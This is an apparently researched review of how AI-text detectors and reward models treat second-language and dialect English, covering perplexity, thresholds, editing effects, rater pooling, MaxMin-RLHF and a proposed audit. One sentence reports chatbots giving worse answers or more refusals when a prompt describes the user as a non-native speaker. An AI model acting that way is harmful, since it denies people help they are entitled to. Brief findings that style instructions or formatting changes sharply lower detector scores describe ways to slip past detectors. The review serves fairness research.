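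The balance between the two also changes as learners improve, but studies disagree about the direction. Surprise rose with proficiency in the English essays Tang and van Hell studied but fell in the Czech essays. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (2025) describes a study by Cong in which it also fell. Cong measured surprise with BERT, which predicts a word from the words on both sides of it, so the choice of language model may explain part of the disagreement.

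Newer detectors may flag learners for some reason other than low perplexity. Al Ali and colleagues ran a commercial detector, Plagramme, on the essays Liang and colleagues had used. It flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23%) and none of the American ones. The gap is much smaller than in 2023 but still large, yet the detector's scores had almost no correlation with perplexity. On the Czech essays, it flagged 2% of those by learners and 1% of those by schoolchildren, which is no real difference.

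The researchers don't know what made Plagramme flag the 21 essays, but they found that a formatting character had affected one of their own detectors. At first, that detector wrongly flagged 28% of the Czech schoolchildren's essays and 48% of the learners'. The schoolchildren's files contained non-breaking spaces, which word processors use to keep two words on the same line. After the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the detector flagged 58% of the schoolchildren's essays.

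### What predictability leaves out

Even a perfect measure of predictability would be incomplete evidence of authorship. The standard way to compare two explanations for a text is the likelihood ratio:

Λ = p(text given AI) / p(text given human)

A ratio above 1 is evidence that AI wrote the text, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that a human did. The probability that AI wrote it also depends on how common AI writing is among the texts being checked. If one language model represents AI writing and another represents human writing, the logarithm of the ratio is the number of tokens times the difference in average surprise per token (the human model's average minus the AI model's).

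The numbers in this example are invented:

| Text | Surprise under the AI model | Surprise under the human model | Human minus AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay by a chatbot | 2.2 | 2.6 | +0.4 |
| Formal essay by a person | 2.4 | 2.3 | −0.1 |
| Casual post by a person | 3.6 | 3.2 | −0.4 |

A detector that uses the last column classifies all three correctly, but one that uses only the first column, with a cut-off of 2.5, also flags the formal essay. That essay is predictable because formal writing follows conventions, and the human model would have accounted for this.

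Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, tested real scoring methods for this fault by measuring how often each rated a formal human text as more machine-like than an informal one, where 50% means no preference. Average surprise did so 68% of the time, and two methods based on how highly a model ranks each word did so 87% and 91% of the time. Binoculars (45%) and Fast-DetectGPT (33%), which compare a text's predictability with what a model would expect in that context, did not have the problem. When Smirnov gradually added the missing human term to a score based on predictability alone, the rate fell from 78% to 51%.

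Adding a model of human writing to the comparison helps L2 writers only if that model represents their writing too. Suppose a learner's essay has a surprise of 2.5 under the AI model. A human model trained only on native speakers' writing might give 2.9 because of the learner's errors, and the ratio would then indicate AI. A human model also trained on learners' essays might give 2.4, and the ratio would indicate a human writer.

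### Formal native prose and corrected learner English

Smirnov argues that detectors that are trained classifiers also respond mostly to how typical a text is, even though they don't calculate perplexity. Typicality here is internal to the classifier, and an outside measure such as GPT-2's perplexity captures it poorly. That would fit the near-zero correlation that Al Ali and colleagues found.

Smirnov's main detector was built on ELECTRA, a small language model. At its default threshold, it flagged 70% of formal student essays by native speakers and 34% of *New York Times* articles, but it missed most AI text produced at a high "temperature", a setting that makes a model choose less likely words.

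These rates depend heavily on the threshold. Smirnov also set it so that the detector caught 90% of AI text of a familiar kind, and then compared ten groups of human texts. The results for seven of them were:

| Human-written texts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Formal student essays by native speakers | 8.0% |
| Academic prose | 7.1% |
| *New York Times* articles | 0.8% |
| Reddit explanations | 0.5% |
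| Exam essays by learners of English | about 0.1% |
| African American English (AAE) | about 0.1% |
| Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English | about 0.1% |

At the default threshold, the same kind of detector had flagged 46.5% of the Hinglish texts. Smirnov concludes that the harm falls on formal prose rather than on nonstandard English. The evidence on dialects is limited because the AAE texts come from interviews, and people speak less formally than they write essays. The result therefore doesn't show how the detector would treat an essay in AAE.

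The learners' mistakes seem to keep their flag rate low. When Smirnov corrected the grammar in learners' essays and changed as little else as possible, the detector's AI score rose by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the rise for fluent native writing. Editing news articles that were already clean had almost no effect, so the rise probably came from removing errors rather than from editing itself. Running a grammar checker could therefore move a learner's essay from a score of 0.40 to above a threshold of 0.5.

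In a seemingly contradictory result, Liang and colleagues found that detectors flagged learners' writing less after ChatGPT had improved the English. ChatGPT's edits enriched the vocabulary, which adds surprising words, while correcting grammar removes surprising errors. Polishing can therefore make a detector more or less likely to flag a learner's writing, depending on which it does more.

### Fairness and unfamiliar AI models

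Smirnov also makes the stronger claim that no detector can be fair to formal writers and still reliably catch text from AI models it wasn't trained on. Smirnov argues that most of what a classifier learns is specific to the AI models in its training data, and that the signal that still works on a new model is typicality, which also makes formal human prose look like AI.

For a detector that uses typicality alone, there is a mathematical limit:

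detection rate − false positive rate ≤ δ

Here δ measures how much AI texts and formal human texts differ in typicality, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If δ is 0.3, a detector that uses only typicality and catches 90% of AI text must flag at least 60% of formal human text. Changing the threshold can't remove this limit. Only another kind of evidence can, so the dispute is about whether such evidence works on new AI models.

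Smirnov's experiments suggest that detectors often can't tell AI text from human writing that is equally typical. When the AI and human texts were matched for typicality, the detector's score for telling them apart fell from 0.85 to 0.58 on unfamiliar AI models, where 0.5 is guessing. The score stayed at 0.99 for news articles like those in its training data. Training a detector not to rely on typicality also ruined its performance on unfamiliar models, without reducing false positives. To catch 90% of text from unfamiliar models, the ELECTRA detector had to flag 69% of formal human writing from other collections.

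That stricter setting didn't reliably protect learners either. Smirnov trained three classifiers to treat groups of writers more evenly. Two of them flagged no more than 13% of learners' essays, but the one built on ELECTRA flagged 46%. In another experiment, a strong penalty for flagging formal essays cut the share of them flagged to 14% but raised the share of learners' essays flagged to 80%. "Fairness" in this study means low false positive rates for formal native prose, so a detector can be fair in this sense and still be very unfair to L2 writers.

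Smirnov's comparison of 56 publicly available detectors supports the trade-off less strongly than it seems to. Detectors that were better at catching unfamiliar AI models tended to be less fair to formal writers, with a rank correlation of −0.85. But Smirnov left out 20 detectors that were poor at both, which makes a negative correlation stronger. The claim that no detector managed both also depends on the exact standard for fairness, since one detector missed it by less than half a percentage point and was almost perfect at catching AI text.

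Smirnov acknowledges that the claim has limited scope. When the human texts came from the same kind of source as the training data, a detector that caught 90% of AI text flagged 13% of formal writing rather than 69%. A larger, 8-billion-parameter detector flagged 61% of *New York Times* articles by default, but changing its threshold cut this to 16%, and it still caught 90% of AI text. Commercial detectors such as Pangram also rarely flagged formal writing in independent tests. Companies can keep retraining their detectors on new AI models, so they may seldom face the conditions where the trade-off is worst.

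### The same manuscripts before and after editing

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 documents by non-native writers with versions of the same documents that professional editors had corrected. Over half were academic papers and more than a third were admissions documents. The documents came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers. Its rules let editors use AI to check for mechanical errors but not to rewrite text.

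The researchers ran 13 freely available detectors on both versions. For documents from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have played much part, the false positive rates ranged from about 0% to 100%. These are seven of the detectors:

| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| RADAR | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% |
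| MAGE | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| LastDE+ | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Another table in the paper gives different rates for the same years, such as 16.7% and 7.6% for MAGE and 88.3% and 86.4% for RADAR, but the changes go in the same direction.

The highest rates reflect the thresholds more than the writers. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used a cut-off of 0.5 for all of them. One detector, log-rank, measures how high each word stands in a language model's list of guesses. After the conversion, it cleared a document only if the typical word was roughly the model's 245th guess or later. The average scores imply that the typical word in these manuscripts was about the fourth or fifth guess, so the detector flagged everything. A rate near zero isn't necessarily good either, because the study included no AI-written texts and can't show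 whether a detector that flagged nobody would have caught any.

The changes between the two versions are more reliable, because both were scored against the same cut-off. Editing raised some detectors' scores and lowered others', and heavier editing generally had a larger effect. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 in the least-edited fifth of the documents and by 0.21 in the most-edited fifth. But the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in how much any detector's scores changed.

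Scores based directly on predictability mostly rose, which fits Smirnov's result for grammar correction. Park and colleagues suggest that classifier scores tend to fall, but they fell for only two of their three classifiers and didn't fall for Smirnov's ELECTRA classifier. An L2 researcher who pays for editing therefore can't tell whether it will make a false flag more or less likely unless they know which detector a journal uses.

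Wordvice has a commercial interest in showing that a flag on an edited manuscript doesn't prove AI use. This is a reason for caution, particularly about the documents from after 2022, because readers must trust that the editors followed the rules. It matters less for the older documents, because there was little AI writing to hide at the time.

### Genre and writing conditions

The kind of writing can matter more than the writer's first language. In Al Ali and colleagues' Czech data, thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT had an average surprise of 2.34, close to the 2.14 of GPT-4o's newspaper-style text and far below that of essays by learners or schoolchildren. The simplest detector the researchers built flagged 80% of the abstracts, but only 9% of the learners' essays and 6% of the schoolchildren's.

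Za'rour and Altakhaineh (2026), in *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing*, argue that academic English by second-language (L2) writers is especially likely to be mistaken for AI text because it combines stock phrases with a steady formal tone. This is plausible, but their evidence is weak because they studied manuscripts by a single author whom detectors had repeatedly flagged, and they used simulated detectors rather than real ones.

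The instructions a writer follows can also change the score. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) gave four AI models the same 45 writing tasks in Russian with different briefs. Each comparison used two texts from the same model, so any change in score came from the brief. Compared with a neutral brief, a strict editorial brief raised the AI score on a style index by 3.3 points out of 100 and also raised a trained classifier's score.

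Texts written under an instruction to avoid typical signs of AI writing scored as less machine-like on the index, the classifier and a measure of predictability, but an LLM judge rated them as slightly more machine-like. The classifier's results covered only marketing texts written for search engines, and an instruction may affect people differently from AI models. Still, if strict instructions make people's writing more uniform too, a gap between two groups of writers may partly reflect the tasks they were given. TOEFL candidates, for example, write to a time limit for examiners who reward a clear structure.

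Kirichenko also ran the classifier on human-written Russian texts published before 2022. It typically flagged 6.6% of scientific papers, 3.4% of translations and 1.3% of news articles. Only the scientific papers were labeled as formal, so the study can't separate the effect of formality from that of other features of scientific writing. It also didn't include a group of language learners.

In one case, removing the bold type from an AI-written document, without changing its wording, made the software treat some headings as ordinary sentences. The classifier's estimated probability that a machine wrote the document fell from at least 97% to between 3% and 23%, depending on the classifier version.

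### Why do the results for learners conflict?

Liang and colleagues' detectors flagged most of the learners' exam essays, while Smirnov's flagged hardly any. Different thresholds could produce much of that difference, as the Hinglish results show. But they can't explain the gap Liang and colleagues found between L2 and native writers, because each detector used the same threshold for both groups.

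The choice of native writers for comparison probably matters more. Liang and colleagues compared TOEFL candidates with 13- and 14-year-olds, whose essays are likely to be less formal and to contain plenty of mistakes. Smirnov compared learners with native speakers writing careful, formal essays. Learners' writing can easily be more predictable than the teenagers' essays but less predictable than the formal ones.

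If so, the L2 writers most at risk may be those in the middle, who make few errors but still rely on common words and set phrases. Beginners' mistakes make their writing less predictable, and very advanced writers have a wider vocabulary. No study has tested this directly. Predictability also can't be the whole explanation, because most of the detectors in Stowe and colleagues' study were still more likely to flag English-language learners after the researchers adjusted for perplexity.

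The length of a text also affects how reliably detectors classify it. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin responded to Liang and colleagues' study by saying its detector had a significant gap between native and non-native writers only on texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. This is the company's own finding, but there is a statistical reason to expect more errors on short texts. An average over 100 words varies about 1.7 times as much by chance as an average over 300, so a few stock phrases can get a short answer flagged but would hardly affect the score of a full essay.

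## What reduces the penalty, and when is preferring standard English fair?

Whether it is fair to score standard English higher depends on what the score is for. A score can measure a text's English, measure its content, or steer which variety of English a chatbot uses in its replies.

A language examiner is right to give "I am agree with you" a lower mark than "I agree with you", because the test measures form. The marking can still be unfair if the examiner mistakes a normal feature of Indian English for a learner's error, or gives equally skilled writers different marks because of their first languages.

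When a score is meant to measure content, a gap between the two versions of a matched pair is an error. If two answers give a tenant the same advice about a deposit, a missing article in one doesn't make it less useful. But some language mistakes change the advice. A German speaker may write "you must not tell the landlord" to mean "you don't have to tell the landlord", because the German *muss nicht* means "need not". An answer with that mistake deserves its lower score.

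Preference data often mixes judgments of form and content, because raters say only which answer is better overall. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, argues that developers typically tell raters to put correctness and consistency first, and that raters come to apply this standard even when it counts against the English they speak themselves. The argument is theoretical and not based on measurements of raters' choices, but developers can check whether their own guidelines give this instruction.

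For a chatbot's replies, no answer key exists. The best evidence is what speakers say they want, and they disagree.

### Do AAE speakers want replies in AAE?

In *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025), 12 university students who often used AAE rated the chatbot's side of 100 written conversations. Three language models had each rewritten the chatbot's lines in light, medium and heavy AAE. The students rated a standard English version above all nine AAE versions on every trait, and the gaps were especially large for trustworthiness and suitability for the chatbot's role.

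Some of this was probably a reaction to poorly generated AAE. The heavy versions, which the students liked least, averaged more than three respelled pronunciations per reply. Students also said that most of the models sounded like a young man, although the researchers had asked for a middle-aged woman. Eight students rated spoken versions and gave the highest rating to an African American voice with standard English wording, so they didn't object to every sign of a shared background. All the students came from one university, and they judged other people's conversations rather than their own.

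Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, found a similar but smaller preference among 498 AAE speakers. Participants watched short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the color of a woman's watch. For each question, they could accept a chatbot's suggestion or work out the answer themselves. One chatbot used AAE and the other standard English.

The roughly 400 participants who recognized that one chatbot was using African American English (AAE) accepted slightly more suggestions from the standard English chatbot (d = 0.12) and trusted it slightly more (d = 0.19). When asked to choose, they preferred it more clearly (d = 0.44). In comments, some participants found the AAE chatbot relatable, while others called it unnatural or mocking. One disliked the idea of an AI using AAE, especially if its programmer wasn't Black. Another said the AAE chatbot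 didn't seem to know "proper English".

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which English a language model should use in different settings. Most wanted either standard English or a way to switch. They favored standard English most for formal uses such as email, and were more willing to let software adapt to their dialect in text messages.

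In a separate test, 228 Black Americans judged models' AAE continuations of people's interview answers and tweets. They found them as authentic as the real continuations and didn't consider them mocking. The models had been shown examples of real AAE, which may explain why they did better than Finch and colleagues' chatbots. People may also accept AAE in a continuation of a Black speaker's words but not as the voice of a company's product. If so, better AAE would not fully remove the preference for replies in standard English.

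In *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) argue against always replying in standard English. They say this default presents one variety as correct and others as deficient, and that people's tendency to trust automated systems strengthens the message. If a chatbot also gives dialect speakers worse answers, they learn to switch to standard English to get better ones. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a shared standard can help people understand each other and gain access to education, but say these benefits have always been uneven. Software can also support several varieties at once, which a school or government office may struggle to do.

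Smith and colleagues don't recommend automatically imitating a user's dialect either. Imitation can produce stereotypes, and it can help outsiders pose as members of a community, as Russian misinformation accounts did when they pretended to be Black Americans. It can also be inaccurate. Ugwuanyi describes a test in which ChatGPT, asked to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English, exaggerated the dialect's features and borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin. Smith and colleagues conclude that no single behavior is correct, and that the more important question is why a few companies get to decide.

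The disagreement is partly about how much weight to give preferences that stigma may have shaped. The comment about "proper English" suggests stigma plays some part, but it would be patronizing to overrule AAE speakers on that basis. Standard English by default, with an easy way to change it, fits the survey answers best. With that default, a reward model scores replies incorrectly if it still rates the standard reply higher after a user has asked for AAE. It should also judge answers to AAE questions accurately, because people who want standard replies still need the chatbot to understand their questions.

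None of this shows what L2 users want. Basoah and colleagues also tested 487 speakers of queer slang, who had no clear preference between the two chatbots, so preferences can differ even between groups in the same experiment. L2 users also have different options to choose from. Few are likely to want a reply with a learner's mistakes, but they may differ over whether it should use simpler words, correct their English or switch to their first language. PRISM's participants, many of them L2 speakers, valued fluent answers, but a fluent answer can also use simple words.

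### Recruiting raters and recording their language

The easiest remedy is to ask raters about their first language, English level and dialects, and to record how many comparisons each person supplies. This doesn't change any scores by itself, but without it developers can't tell whether the scores consistently disadvantage one group.

Such records could also help settle disputes like the one over "delve". Ugwuanyi found that, in a large collection of online news, "delve into" was most common in the English of several Asian countries, including Malaysia and India, and that Nigeria was not near the top. This weakens the case for treating the word as distinctively Nigerian, but only the companies' records could show what Nigerian raters chose.

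Recruiting more L2 and dialect speakers as raters costs more and may not change the result. In the earlier pooling example, the minority had to supply over 40% of the labels before its preferred style scored higher. Few dialects or first languages could reach that share on their own, and a developer that gave it to one of them would have few labels left for the others. New raters also can't change much if the guidelines or the available answers favor standard English.

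### Separate reward models for separate groups

A developer can avoid outvoting a minority of raters by not pooling their choices with the majority's. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed an early way to do this in *MaxMin-RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They first measured the problem by training a single reward model on the combined choices of two groups of raters with different tastes, both played by GPT-4.

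| Majority to minority raters | Accuracy on the majority's choices | Accuracy on the minority's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 2:1, the reward model was already no better than a coin toss at predicting what the minority preferred.

MaxMin-RLHF instead trains one reward model per group. If the developer didn't record who belongs to which group, the method assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters' choices, and repeats. In the experiment, this put every simulated rater in the right group after four rounds. With real raters, the groups might not match language backgrounds. They could separate people who like short answers from people who like long ones.

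The method then trains a single chatbot to make this quantity as large as possible:

min(R_A, R_B) − β × D

R_A and R_B are the average scores that the two groups' reward models give the chatbot's answers, D is the chatbot's distance from the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty for that distance. Because only the lower average counts, each step of training improves the answers for whichever group is currently worse off.

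Chakraborty and colleagues tried this on three pairs of simulated groups and compared the results with the original chatbot's answers. The MaxMin chatbot won 56% to 60% of comparisons by the minority's standards, while a chatbot trained on a 10:1 mixture won only 45% or 46%. The majority did at least as well with MaxMin as with the mixture. But each test used just 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the answers.

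Which group the formula treats as worse off can also depend on where each reward model happens to put its zero, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes only the differences between scores. Suppose group A's model scores a style, X, 0.8 points above the alternative, and group B's scores it 1.4 points below. If both models give the alternative a score of zero, any use of X pulls group B's average below zero, and training pushes the chatbot never to write X. If both instead give X a score of zero, with the raters' choices unchanged, any use of the alternative pulls group A's average below zero, and training pushes the chatbot always to write X.

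A developer could instead compare each group's gain over the starting model. But these tastes are so directly opposed that any change would make one group worse off, so the chatbot would stay as it was. A single chatbot can satisfy both groups only when their wishes are compatible. In Chakraborty and colleagues' smallest experiment, for example, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and the trained model wrote short, positive reviews.

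MaxMin also works less well when little of the data comes from the minority, because the minority's reward model then has too few choices to learn from. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film review experiment with different shares of minority data. The minority did roughly as well as the majority only once it supplied about 20% of the data. Similarly, Guo and colleagues' science scorers strayed from the human pattern only when they had little data.

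Mukherjee and colleagues address the problem by learning a common set of traits, such as accuracy or brevity, from everyone's choices. They then need each group's own data only to estimate how much weight that group gives each trait. This method raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin. It should suit L2 raters if they value the same traits as other people but weight them differently. It may work less well for a preference that hardly appears in the majority's data, such as a wish for replies in AAE.

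Other successors address different weaknesses. *APPA* (2026) gives every group some weight at each step, because MaxMin focuses on the worst-off group and discards what the others could contribute. *MPO* (2025) criticizes MaxMin's unstable training and the resources needed to build several reward models. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims to give each group influence in proportion to its size without needing a record of who belongs to it, which would help with older datasets. However, speakers of a dialect would still have very little influence if they made up only 2% of raters.

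In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) come closest to a test on real language groups. They used PRISM to train separate reward models for raters in seven countries: Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. They first had a general reward model predict which answer each rater preferred. They then dropped the pairs it predicted correctly, since these contain nothing specific to the country, and trained on the rest.

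One general model's average accuracy on a country's choices was 58.6%. Ordinary further training on all of the country's data raised it to 62.1%, and the best version of the new method reached 63.4% with a third to a half as much data. Most of the gain therefore came from simply having local data. The benefit of ordinary training didn't simply follow first language. Accuracy rose most in Mexico, by 9 points, but it also rose by 6 in New Zealand, where most people are native English speakers, and fell by 2 in South Africa.

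The method's weighting could work against dialect speakers. To limit the influence of extreme or careless choices, it gives each remaining pair a weight of exp(−gap/β), where the gap is how far the general model scored the rejected answer above the chosen one. With β set to 1, a gap of 0.3 points gives a weight of 0.74, and a gap of 2 points gives 0.14. If the general model strongly favors standard English, a rater's choice of an AAE reply will look like an outlier and get little weight.

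Separate reward models also require the developer to know which one to use for each person. Guessing from a user's writing is risky, since several chatbots gave worse answers or more refusals when a prompt described the user as a non-native speaker. A setting that users control avoids the need to guess.

### Training and instructing models to ignore form

If the score is for content, a developer can train the reward model on matched pairs so that form stops affecting it. One way is to add a term to the usual training loss:

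total loss = ranking loss + λ × (score of version 1 − score of version 2)²

The two versions have the same content in different English, and λ sets how strongly training pushes their scores together. The ranking loss is still needed because a reward model that gave every answer the same score would minimize the second term.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, who found that paraphrasing made reward models less accurate, also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. This roughly halved the loss of accuracy on harder chat questions and also helped with other kinds of rewording. They didn't use dialects or learner English, but the mechanism is the same. The Llama model that became less prone to stereotyping after training on sentences with learner errors provides related evidence for L2 English, although it answered questions rather than scoring answers.

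The quality of the pairs would limit the benefit. A reward model trained on rule-converted AAE may learn to ignore strange spellings without becoming any fairer to AAE as people write it. If the pairs include mistakes that change the meaning, such as the German speaker's "must not", the reward model will learn to overlook bad advice. Mire and colleagues also warn that more data and better engineering can hide biases from earlier training without removing them.

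Closing the score gap wouldn't make chatbots start replying in AAE. If an AAE reply and its standard English counterpart earn the same reward, reinforcement learning doesn't change their relative odds, and the starting models hardly ever write AAE unprompted. Training would stop discouraging AAE replies, which seems right when the user hasn't stated a preference. When a prompt requests a particular variety, the two replies aren't equally good, so the developer should leave those pairs out.

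Telling a judge to ignore form is easy but unreliable. Jadhav and colleagues' two models marked down non-native phrasing in essays despite such an instruction, though the penalty might have been larger without it. Naming the dialect made human raters more lenient in Sap and colleagues' study, but it made some LLM judges more biased in Kondapally and colleagues' study. Developers should therefore test any such instruction on matched pairs, separately for people and for each LLM judge, before relying on it.

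Developers could instruct human raters to score content and language separately, then train on the content score alone. Raters may still let one judgment influence the other, as happened when raters thought less of the learners who wrote the Japanese emails.

### Which detector policy is safest for L2 writers?

A stricter threshold is the easiest change a school can make, and it reduces false flags for everyone, but it doesn't necessarily make the detector fairer. Suppose the scores of native and L2 writers follow bell curves of the same width, but L2 writers score half a standard deviation higher on average. A threshold that flags 5% of native writers would flag about 13% of L2 writers, and one that flags 1% of native writers would flag about 3.4% of L2 writers. The gap shrinks from about 8 percentage points to 2.4, but L2 writers go from 2.5 times as likely to be flagged as native writers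 to 3.4 times as likely. A stricter threshold also makes the detector miss more AI text, and Smirnov's results suggest that this problem is worst for text from AI models the detector wasn't trained on.

Calibrating a detector on learner text means choosing its threshold using essays that L2 writers are known to have written themselves. A single threshold for everybody, strict enough to protect the group most at risk, is better than a separate one for L2 students, which would require the school to label them. The samples have to be large. If a detector flags none of 100 learner essays, its false positive rate could easily be 1%, because a detector with that rate would flag none of them 37% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence takes about 300 essays with no false flags, for each group of learners the school wants to protect.

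Calibration also has to be repeated. Hao trained detectors on essays by different OpenAI models and tested each detector on essays by the other models. Detectors trained on GPT-4 and several similar models worked well on essays by any model in that group, but poorly on essays by o4-mini and GPT-5. A detector trained on essays from all the models worked well on each of them, so Hao recommends retraining as new models appear. Each retraining could change the errors on learners' essays, but the experiment didn't measure this.

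Drafts and keystroke records can help a wrongly flagged student, however predictable the student's English is. Hao explains that people typing their own essays pause, go back and revise irregularly, while someone who pastes or copies out a finished text leaves few of these traces. But an L2 writer who drafts in another language and then types out a translation may look like someone copying. Keystroke records also raise privacy concerns, because typing patterns are distinctive enough to identify people. These records work best as evidence a student can offer in defense, or as part of a supervised exam with clear rules.

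Another option for exams with fixed questions is a tool Hao helped develop. It compares each essay with a large pool of AI-generated essays on the same question, perhaps 200, and looks for long overlapping passages. Students can inspect and dispute an overlap, unlike a low perplexity score. Candidates who memorized the same stock phrases could still produce some overlap by chance, and the method is impractical when teachers keep setting new questions.

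Some universities have stopped using detectors. Hao, who works for ETS, opposes outright bans, comparing them to banning cars because of accidents. The comparison is strongest for standardized exams, where ETS found its own detectors unbiased. But Hao's doubts about accuracy elsewhere support a ban on using detectors to accuse students over ordinary coursework.

Banning detectors doesn't protect L2 students if teachers act on their own suspicions instead. The experts in Stowe and colleagues' study recognized AI essays no better than chance. Hao's advice to combine homework with supervised writing is useful with or without a detector, as long as teachers take into account that L2 writers may write much better with time and a dictionary. Companies that check raters' writing could similarly respond to a flag by reviewing the person's work, never by removing them automatically.

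### An audit for L2 English

Smith and colleagues recommend that developers test for harm by language variety, as they already do for race and gender, and publish the results. For L2 English, an audit could test score, ranking and reply style separately, as Mire and colleagues did, but with text that L2 writers wrote themselves.

The testers would collect 3,000 real questions for chatbots from native speakers of five languages with different grammars, such as Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean and Spanish. For each language, they would collect 200 questions at each level of English (basic, intermediate and advanced). An editor would make two copies of each question, one with only the errors corrected and one that reads as if a native English speaker wrote it, because errors and word choice can affect models differently. The original writer would confirm, through an interpreter if necessary, that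 all three versions mean the same thing.

The same people would also write short answers to some of the questions, and editors would correct those the same way. Indian English speakers whose first language is Hindi should say which features of their dialect they consider normal, so that editors don't "correct" them.

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
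| Score | The English of the answer | The question and the content of the answer | The original scores lower than the corrected version |
| Ranking accuracy | The English of the question | One good and one bad answer, both in standard English | The bad answer wins more often after the original question |
| Reply style | Whether the reply is plain or elaborate, or corrects the user's English | The question and the advice | The scores conflict with what L2 users prefer |

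The score test matters most when a model grades people's own writing, and the ranking test matters most when the model is used to train a chatbot. To test reply style, the testers would first ask L2 users at each proficiency level to choose between the replies, since nobody can decide in advance which one is right.

Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. Scoring harmless paraphrases of the corrected texts would show how much any change of wording affects scores. Testing questions by native speakers with ordinary typing errors would show whether a model has a particular problem with L2 English or reacts to all errors alike. Either problem would harm L2 writers, but the remedies might differ.

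The sample is large enough to detect a modest drop in accuracy. Suppose a reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly when the questions are corrected and 76% when they are left as written, with 8% of pairs going from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. Testers would need about 590 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, and the design has 600 for each first language and 1,000 for each level of English. The 200 questions from a smaller group, such as Korean speakers with basic English, would be too few to judge alone, so testers should publish those results only as a guide to where to collect more.

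Testers should use the Bradley–Terry formula to report score gaps as probabilities, so that readers can compare reward models with different scales. They should then ask the finished chatbot the same questions and have people check its answers, since training may weaken or magnify a reward model's bias.
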